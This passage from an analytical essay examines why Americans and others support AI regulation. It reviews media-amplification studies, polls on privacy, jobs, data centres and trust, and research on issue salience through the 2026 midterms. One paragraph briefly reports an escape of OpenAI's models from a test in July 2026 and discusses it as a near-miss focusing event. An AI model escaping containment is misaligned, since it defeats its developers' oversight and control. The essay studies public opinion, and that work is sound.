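Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues directly examined the link between coverage and opinion in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). They gathered 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and repeatedly surveyed the same people over roughly the same months. The survey had 1,212 usable respondents at the start of the year and 750 by the autumn. The researchers estimated each person's exposure by multiplying the number of days a week the person read each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks, then adding up the results across outlets. A second version of the score also accounted for how positive or negative the articles were.

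Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the study's statistical model predicts that 54% of heavy news readers would learn about it between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of light readers. But exposure to negative coverage did not make people expect worse effects on society, and coverage that treated ChatGPT as important did not make them expect larger effects. Over time, the share of negative sentences in the news fell and respondents' views became slightly more favourable, although on average they still leaned a little towards thinking ChatGPT would make society worse.

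The exposure score is crude because the researchers knew which newspapers people usually read but not which articles. This imprecision can hide a real effect, but the score still predicted who had heard of ChatGPT, so a large effect on opinion would probably have shown up too. A more serious limitation is that Dutch coverage did not become more alarming in 2023, so there was little alarm that could have spread to readers. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic may not have happened yet.

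Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, looked for amplification in South Korea. They collected 56,468 news articles about generative AI published on Naver, the country's main news portal, in the 18 months to June 2024, and 68,393 of the most popular comments on them. They then used software to group the texts by topic. The articles were mostly about business, including robots, chips, the stock market and the activities of Korean technology firms. The commenters often wrote about other things, such as short selling, the regulation of games and losses on cryptocurrencies.

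Kim and Jung then compared both sets of texts with 22 risks of generative AI that other researchers had identified. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They treated a similarity of 0.5 or more as meaningful.

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
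|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination, or invented answers (0.508) | Leakage of confidential information (0.482) |

Kim and Jung concluded that the media did amplify some risks, but that the effect was largely limited to particular stations and that commenters set their own agenda. The finding fits the Dutch one, though it is weaker evidence. The comments' scores are so close that their order means little. Similar wording does not show that a commenter is worried, and people who post under news articles are not typical of the public. Kim and Jung also acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of how much a risk had grown or shrunk.

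### Experiments with articles and headlines

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's views by deciding at random who reads it. A message of a sentence or two has very little effect on people's views. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some Americans that AI might end humanity and others that it could solve many of the world's problems. Support for developing AI was 55% in the first group, 59% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither message.

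Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment within a national survey of 3,165 Americans. One group read only a definition of AI, a second also read a 426-word mock news article about its benefits, and a third also read a 405-word article about its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs and schools. The researchers concluded that framing, the choice of which side of a subject to stress, strongly influences what people believe about AI and whether they support its development.

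A separate online experiment measured support for regulation itself, using messages about AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages increased support and positive messages reduced it. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that messages from more prestigious sources have more influence.

The largest experiments tested extinction warnings in particular. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 participants in total. Most participants read five headlines with short introductions, which were about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*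 so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint in *Nature*'s editorial that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for their many tests.

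| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The warnings made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in a larger sample three weeks later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that, in the wider debate, attention to AI's immediate harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some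 cases has grown.

These ratings measure perceived danger, not support for rules, but they suggest that one exposure to alarming news shifts opinion modestly. In Belgian experiments on the government's use of AI, people's existing views of government, privacy and AI mattered more than what the researchers told them.

### Small doses, repeated

Defenders of the amplification view reply that nobody forms an opinion from five headlines, and that people meet the same message for years in the news, in films and from friends. In a hypothetical case where each week's news raises someone's concern by 0.05 points and nine-tenths of the accumulated effect survives to the next week, their concern will settle 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 points higher, ten times the effect of one week. If only half survives, it will settle just 0.1 points higher. The argument therefore depends on how fast the effect of a story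 fades, which an experiment cannot show if it measures opinion only once, soon after people have read something. By 2024 the control groups had also lived through a year of warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more warnings on people who had already heard many.

Messages also change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a hazard and had each of them pass it to the next person in a chain. The further a message travelled, the more negative it became, especially when people dreaded the hazard. So the theory may work best for dreaded risks, which AI seems to be. Experiments in which everyone reads the original article don't measure how messages change in retelling.

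The other part of the reply is that coverage may affect which subjects people and governments think about at all. It may do little to change what someone thinks of AI and still lead a minister to take up the issue or a pollster to ask about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individual readers but leave open whether it affects funding and regulators' attention. The events of 2023 support this part of the reply, since officials acted on the warning within months.

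The reply is stronger against the experiments than against the Dutch panel, which followed people through most of a year of ordinary news and found no effect on their judgements. A comparison between heavy and light readers would miss an influence that reached everyone equally, but such an influence should have raised alarm overall, and alarm did not rise. However, the panel covered only one product in one country, and it ended before the louder warnings of 2026.

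Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of news, because participants read an assigned article and answer questions soon afterward. Outside a study, they may scroll past the article or forget it by the evening.

Amplification therefore explains well how AI reached the political agenda so early, but it explains less well why most people want AI regulated when asked. It also fits poorly with what people worry about. Scientists and executives had warned heads of government about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about harms they could already see around them.

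## The view that people object to harms and companies they already know

Another explanation is that harm from AI came before the demand for rules. Officials and researchers look out for a disaster, but a parent may judge AI by what a chatbot tells a teenager. A town may judge it by a company's plan to build a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI and other services, at its edge. Someone who thinks AI is already taking people's jobs or invading their privacy doesn't need a warning about extinction to want it regulated. Most people also know some of the companies, since Google ran a search engine and Meta ran social networks for years before they sold chatbots.

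### Thirteen areas of life

The most detailed evidence for this view is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. Respondents predicted AI's impact on 13 areas over the next ten years. The net rating is the percentage who expected a positive impact minus the percentage who expected a negative one. The rest expected good and bad to balance out, or were not sure.

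| Area | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6 | 69 | −63 |
| Children's safety online | 11 | 61 | −50 |
| Employment and jobs | 12 | 58 | −46 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 12 | 51 | −39 |
| US competition with China | 5 | 43 | −38 |
| Environmental protection | 15 | 48 | −33 |
| Mental health and well-being | 17 | 48 | −31 |
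| Household utility costs | 14 | 38 | −24 |
| Creative arts | 22 | 43 | −21 |
| The economy | 19 | 38 | −19 |
| Education and skills | 29 | 40 | −11 |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24 | 31 | −7 |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57 | 16 | +41 |

The pollsters asked about seven of these areas in February and March 2026 and the other six in June and July, so small differences in rank mean little.

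The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that people gave the worst ratings to the areas closest to their own lives. This is true of the three worst-rated areas, which were privacy, children's safety and jobs. The pattern is weaker among the other areas. Respondents rated competition with China worse than their own utility bills, and they rated education, which affects almost every family, only mildly negative.

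Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it at all. But the two groups hardly differed on privacy (69% and 68% negative) or jobs (57% and 58%), which suggests that fear of the unfamiliar does not explain worries about those two issues.

But the question was about the next ten years, and people can expect AI to damage their privacy without having lost any. The ratings therefore show that people fear familiar kinds of harm, not that they have already suffered them.

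### Work

Jobs are the best place to look for harm that people feel now. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Among those born between 1997 and 2008, the figure was 81%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected AI to reduce American jobs over the next ten years.

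Fewer people feared for their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives a similar figure from Gallup, 27%, up seven points in a year. The Annenberg question was broader, covering the loss of a job or a cut in hours, and 29% of all adults were worried. Since 30% of the sample did not work, that is about two in five workers.

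Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* found that employees who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Good management removed the effect, but otherwise the most frequent users were the most worried, so these workers are not simply reacting to news about the future.

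Actual job losses are harder to find. Brown and Rothschild (2026) suggest in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that AI may not be taking Americans' jobs yet, but that fear of it may already be hurting their confidence.

Fear for one's own job also does not predict support for regulation very well, at least across age groups. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing work to AI, and 57% said the government had done too little to regulate it, the lowest share of any age group. Among people aged 65 and over, most of whom had retired, 8% worried about losing work and 73% said the government had done too little, the highest share. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this 16-point difference in support, although the difference had shrunk to six points by the summer.

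Defenders of the view can answer that people worry about more than their own pay. A retired teacher may want rules because of what AI is doing to schools, or because a grandchild can't find work. This is reasonable, and the fact that 70% expect fewer jobs while 30% fear for their own suggests that many people do think about others. But the older group was also less gloomy than the youngest adults about jobs, privacy and children's safety, yet wanted regulation about as much as they did.

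### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of people objecting to something they can see. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of respondents opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 7% were strongly in favour. In a question with the same wording, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% in the 25 years Gallup has asked about them.

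That comparison fits poorly with psychologists' classic studies of risk. Nuclear power has the highest dread score of the hazards in those studies, yet more Americans would rather live near a reactor than near a data centre. Opponents of data centres seem to be thinking about bills and water. The Quinnipiac poll gave them three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A list can suggest answers, so Gallup's open-ended question is better evidence. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs. Only a minority mentioned AI itself.

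Here, too, people have done more than answer polls. The Annenberg researchers describe protests against data centres in dozens of states, and say that New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. Nothing comparable has happened over the safety testing of AI models, probably partly because residents can lobby a planning board about one building on one site, but few of them would know whom to lobby about a model.

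However, people can object to a data centre without wanting AI regulated. A state could make data centres pay for their own power lines, which might satisfy every opponent with a high electricity bill, while companies went on building whatever models they liked. The view therefore needs something to connect objections to data centres with demand for regulating models, and trust is the usual candidate.

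### Judging the managers instead of the hazard

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, argued that when people don't understand a hazard, they generally judge how dangerous it is by whether they trust those in charge. An airline passenger who can't inspect the engines, for example, may go by their opinion of the airline. People who know a hazard well don't need to rely on trust in this way.

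To test the idea, they asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. For hazards that people knew little about, those with more trust saw less risk and more benefit, and the correlations were strong. For hazards they knew well, trust made no significant difference. Trust also accounted for part of the tendency to see risky things as useless. Slovic and his colleagues attributed that tendency to a general good or bad feeling.

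*Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* explains the same mechanism in terms of control. When people choose a risk themselves, such as climbing, they mainly need to trust themselves. When somebody else controls the risk, the people exposed to it depend on that person's competence and care, and trust makes this dependence tolerable. AI fits this description closely, since a handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it. Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* similarly puts distrust at the centre of conflicts over risk and denies that public ignorance or irrationality causes them.

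If the theory is right, the public's opinion of AI companies should matter more to demand for regulation than its opinion of AI. The public has a very low opinion of the companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. In its March poll, 5% said the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

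Many people also distrust the regulations that AI companies propose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey in which 43% thought the industry's proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to say. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll for a new campaign group in which voters of both parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. This poll adds little, because few people would side with the billionaires on a question like that.

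### Distrusting the regulator as well

Americans trust their government only a little more than they trust big technology companies. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, the largest group trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI.

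Yet 76% of Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Since 76 and 59 add up to 135, at least 35% of adults must want more regulation from a government they do not trust at all on a closely related matter.

People may see no contradiction in this. A law that makes companies publish their test results lets others check them, which is useful even to someone who thinks badly of politicians. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, asked who should determine how such systems develop. Respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations ahead of the technology companies. Verasight found that 89% supported independent review before companies release their most powerful systems, and 80% supported letting the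 federal government block a risky one. The nine-point gap may reflect doubts about the government, or the fact that blocking a product is a stronger measure than reviewing it.

### Weaknesses in the theory of trust

The original study was small, and a much larger one failed to confirm its finding. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people the same questions about 33 risks, having published their analysis plan in advance. The results contradicted the claim that trust matters mainly when people lack knowledge. In exploratory analyses, which had not been planned in detail, people seemed to rely on trust when they felt they had too little personal control over a risk. The sample consisted largely of students, and the average age was 27.

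The correction may not matter much for AI, because most people lack both knowledge of the technology and control over it. A bigger problem is that Siegrist and Cvetkovich, and later Pauer and colleagues, asked about trust in the authorities that regulate a hazard, while polls about AI mostly measure distrust of industry. Pauer and colleagues cite earlier work on Covid-19, meat and climate change in which trust in authorities, but not trust in industry, was linked to how people judged the risk when they felt they lacked control.

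The Quinnipiac poll on representation also does not fit the theory well. Under the theory, people who can't judge the technology judge its leaders instead. But among those who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 69% did not know enough about the leaders to say whether the leaders represented them. Only 29% thought the leaders did not represent them, compared with 64% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. So distrust was most common among people who thought they understood AI. Similarly, 56% of Verasight's respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe.

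Trust could also result from what people think of a technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food to test whether trust in regulators shapes acceptance of the food or acceptance shapes trust. The data fitted the second explanation better. A general good or bad feeling explained much of the correlation among perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance. On this reading, people who dislike AI would dislike its makers too, and their distrust of the makers would not explain their dislike of AI. Siegrist (2021), in the literature review *Trust and Risk Perception*, concedes that the importance of trust varies between hazards and between groups of people, and that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes.

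### Electricity bills and off switches

This view least easily explains support for rules against dangers that nobody has yet experienced. Proposed AI rules of this kind include a guaranteed off switch for powerful systems, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and limits on how fast companies may develop new models.

This view explains well why people want to slow AI development. In September, Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing development while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A person who worries only about jobs has a good reason to want a slower pace, because it would give workers and schools time to adjust.

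Support for testing rules is harder to interpret. Quinnipiac asked about "independent safety standards" and Verasight about a system "found to pose a risk", but neither question specified the danger. A respondent who imagined a model that helps terrorists make a virus would say yes, and so would one who imagined a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. The 86% support for independent standards therefore isn't evidence for either interpretation.

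An off switch for AI would not lower electricity bills, protect privacy or prevent most job losses. The closest poll question to it is the Associated Press-NORC one on keeping AI under human control, which about as many people called important as protecting workers. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Known harms alone do not explain these answers. But when the Quinnipiac poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A majority therefore see people as the greater danger, as one would expect if they were judging the companies and users they know.

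### Whether distrust carries over

Defenders of the view therefore argue that distrust caused by familiar harms extends to unfamiliar capabilities. If a company has been careless with its customers' data, those customers have some reason to think it will be careless with a system that could hack into a bank. This inference is often sensible, and customers can make it without understanding the system because it is about the company's character. Distrust may also build up faster than it fades. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, cite Slovic's finding that bad news about nuclear energy affected trust much more than good news did.

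The evidence that this happens with AI is mostly indirect. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies over data centres a key predictor of wanting regulation, but measuring how much it adds requires statistical tests that account for other differences between people. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while the share wanting more AI regulation barely changed. The two should have risen together if anger spread readily from one subject to the other. A more convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers told a random half of participants about a company's breach of privacy, then asked everyone about a law on AI systems that might escape control. If the half told about the breach supported the law more, distrust would have carried over.

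Distrust can't be the whole explanation. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 10% of adults must therefore have both trusted the leaders and supported the standards, which is about two-fifths of everyone who trusted them. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who did not support the standards trusted the leaders.

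Sjöberg doubted that either dread or trust explains much, and his reason for doubting the role of trust may account for these people. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study of genetically modified food, describes a referendum in the Swedish town of Storuman on a nuclear waste repository. People may trust the experts on such a project and still vote against it. Sjöberg's explanation was that they doubt the science itself, because they think some harmful effects are still undiscovered. He called confidence in the science epistemic trust, and follow-up studies found that it was more closely linked to perceived risk than trust in the people in charge was. Someone could likewise think that the head of an AI company is honest and competent, and still want outsiders to test its models, because the company's own researchers say they do not fully understand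 them.

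## The view that support is wide but weak until something goes wrong

Someone can distrust the head of an AI company and want outsiders to test its models, but still choose a candidate based on petrol prices. This would not surprise political scientists who study how governments choose which problems to work on. Many popular ideas never become law because their supporters do not care enough to reward or punish politicians over them. On this view, AI regulation is another such idea, and legislators will feel little pressure to act until an AI system causes terrible harm.

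### Why a majority may not move a legislator

Salience is how much people care about an issue compared with other issues, not which side they take. It matters because legislators who want to keep their seats care less about how many people hold an opinion than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 80,000 voters in a district favour a rule and 10,000 oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents would vote on that issue alone, a legislator who backs the rule gains 800 votes and loses 1,000. If 2% of supporters would, the legislator gains 1,600 votes, for a net gain of 600.

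American gun law is the standard example. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans then told pollsters they favoured background checks on all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to contact officials and give money over the issue. Even a horrifying event may not be enough to pass a law.

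Research on other issues is consistent with this. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein's 2003 review, concluded that public opinion often affects policy, and affects it more when the issue is salient.

Unlike with gun control, there is little sign that many opponents of AI regulation would vote on the issue, and only 9% of Americans told the Quinnipiac poll that they were against independent safety standards. Supporters would therefore not have to care very much to outweigh them. The strongest opposition comes from companies, which have money and lobbyists but few votes, and legislators can safely side with them as long as voters aren't paying attention. In a survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staffers listed inflation among the three issues they predicted would matter most to voters in the 2026 midterms,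 and 6% listed AI or data centres.

### Disasters and policy windows

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event, or a series of them, alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve it. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, and public attention moves to another problem. Interest settles at a low level, though the laws and agencies that governments set up at the height of the alarm often survive.

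Public opinion on AI has features of two stages in Downs's issue-attention cycle. Most people already say they are worried, as they would after the public becomes alarmed, but few of them pay much attention to the subject, as in the years before. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority and arise from arrangements that benefit many others. AI's everyday harms meet both conditions, since more than a billion people use the technology.

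In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much, drawing on his interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal while nobody in power is interested. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it may close within months. People with a favourite proposal wait for a window and then present the proposal as the answer to recent events. A disaster can open a window, but so can an election that changes who is in power.

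In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies usually have an advantage on technical subjects. When everyone learns of an oil spill on the same day, the industry has no chance to settle the matter quietly, and people listen to its critics. Finding out how often focusing events have led to new laws would require looking at the history of earlier technologies.

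Birkland's definition of a focusing event does not require many deaths, so a near miss could qualify. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But OpenAI disclosed the escape itself and so gave the first account of it, whereas an oil company may have to respond to a spill that is already on television. The escape also had few visible victims. If near misses affected public opinion as disasters do, AI should have ranked high among voters' concerns by the autumn.

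### Where voters rank AI

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

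In these figures, people who say that AI will probably wipe out humanity also seem only slightly likelier than others to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI, about 2% do both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who rank AI must come from the remaining 73% of voters, which is about one in eighteen. Both ratios are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

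Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this. Jain compared the situation to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. That example supports the idea that an event can make people act on an opinion they already hold, though the event was a court decision and not an accident. The extinction answers may also have other explanations. Some respondents may have been thinking of a distant future, and others may have ticked "likely" without much thought because their answer had no consequences for them.

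AI ranks lower still in other polls. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 3% put it in their top two. The figures in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) were 2% and 4%, a change too small to mean much, while the cost of living got 45%. Echelon Insights asked the same question in its *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) but left AI off the list of 15 issues. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts, conducted between 5 and 14 May, 1% thought AI should be Congress's top priority.

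A list can remind people of issues they would not have thought of, so it is useful to let them answer in their own words. The Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 1,793 adults to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. The economy came first, at 27%, and technology or AI got 2%, the same as crime and twice as much as education. Another 27% named nothing.

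The news had been full of AI for months by October, but the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). The AI-related item whose score is public, data-centre construction, did fairly well. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 30% of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. In Pew's October survey, 84% of voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) list democracy, health care, education, immigration and foreign policy, but not AI, as other issues that a majority rated very important.

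### Why 77% and 1% can both be right

Fox News began a poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15 May 2026, the day after Navigator finished its interviews in the contested districts, and the results seem very different. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% very urgent. Asked which regulations should take priority, 80% chose those that protect the public and 19% those that promote innovation.

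In October the Associated Press and NORC asked about AI in ways that fall between these extremes. They found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, report from the same survey that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living. The figure for AI falls as respondents have to give up more in order to choose it:

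| What respondents did | Share for AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Said how urgent federal action on AI rules was | 77% | Balara |
| Rated new AI laws as a priority for Congress | about 40% | Sanders and Catalini |
| Said whether AI was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Chose their top two issues | 6% | Jain |
| Chose the two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | Puck |
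| Named one issue for candidates to talk about | 2% | Pew Research Center |
| Chose one top priority for Congress | 1% | Navigator Research |

The polls surveyed different people at different times, so the exact gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. In another Navigator survey, where people could choose five issues, 21% chose AI.

When a survey asks about issues one by one, people can call many of them very important. In Pew's October survey, the shares of voters who gave the six leading issues that rating were 84%, 73%, 68%, 62%, 59% and 57%. These add up to 403%, so the average voter called about four of the six very important. In a ranking, each person can pick only one or two issues, so AI can rise only if another issue falls.

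Rankings have their own distortions. In July, Pew asked the other half of its sample the same question about candidates but gave them a short list of issues. Health care got 19% with the list and 4% when people answered in their own words, while the economy got 47% with the list and 27% without it. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how much it would have gained. People may also be concerned about AI without naming it. Someone who answers "cost of living", for example, may be angry about an electricity bill that they blame on a data centre.

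Which measure matters more depends on the decision. An election resembles a ranking because voters have to weigh every issue in one choice between candidates. Ordinary lawmaking is less like a ranking because Congress takes up bills on many subjects that few people would name as the country's biggest issue. A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill may care more about answers to the direct question, provided that enough constituents will notice the vote.

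### How salience could rise without a disaster

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different account of how issues become prominent. They argued that most policies change little for long periods because a small circle of officials, companies and specialists manages each subject under a public image that suits them. Change comes in bursts, when critics attach a new image to the subject and take their case to a different venue, such as a court, a state legislature or another committee of Congress. Each success attracts more attention and more critics. According to Baumgartner and Jones, opponents of nuclear power had done much of this before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident sped up a change already under way.

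Something similar may be happening to AI. Public discussion has moved from clever chatbots towards jobs, children and electricity bills, and much of the conflict has moved to the states. The dispute over preemption, a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI, is over where AI policy is made. According to *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), Republican leaders twice failed to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a light national framework instead.

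Data centres are the best evidence that salience can grow without a disaster, since no accident at one caused voters' concern. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that just before the election, 42% of registered voters told Reuters and Ipsos that limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue. For keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, on which politicians had campaigned for years, the figure was 38%. In Pew's October survey, 61% of voters disliked elected officials who support data centres in their area and 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44% and 14%.

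People who vote are more likely to want AI regulation than people who don't. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,840 registered voters whose voting records the company had checked. Of those who had voted in a primary, 71% wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 59% of those who had voted in the 2024 general election and 50% of those who had not voted in it. Verasight concluded that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians. Part of the difference may be due to age, since older people vote more, and in the Fox poll 84% of voters aged 65 and over called action on AI urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Legislators who fear losing a primary have reason to care about the difference whatever its cause. But these figures don't show how much the issue affects votes, since voters could all want strict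 rules and still choose candidates based on inflation.

Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes directly. In January 2026 they surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. They told each respondent that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. They chose the party and the position at random. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties, especially among their own party's voters. Supporting preemption hurt candidates in all six of the states they studied closely, though Republicans nationwide were fairly neutral about it.

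The random assignment makes this good evidence about which positions voters like, but weaker evidence that they would act on those preferences. Toscano and Stone themselves caution against taking what people say about changing their vote at face value. Respondents also heard only one thing about the candidate, which made AI salient, whereas a real campaign would also have told them about prices, the war and the president.

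### The midterm vote

The elections of 3 November 2026 tested how much AI mattered to voters compared with other issues. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and voters mostly cited issues other than AI. In the Associated Press's election-day poll, reported in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% said the cost of living would decide their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI.

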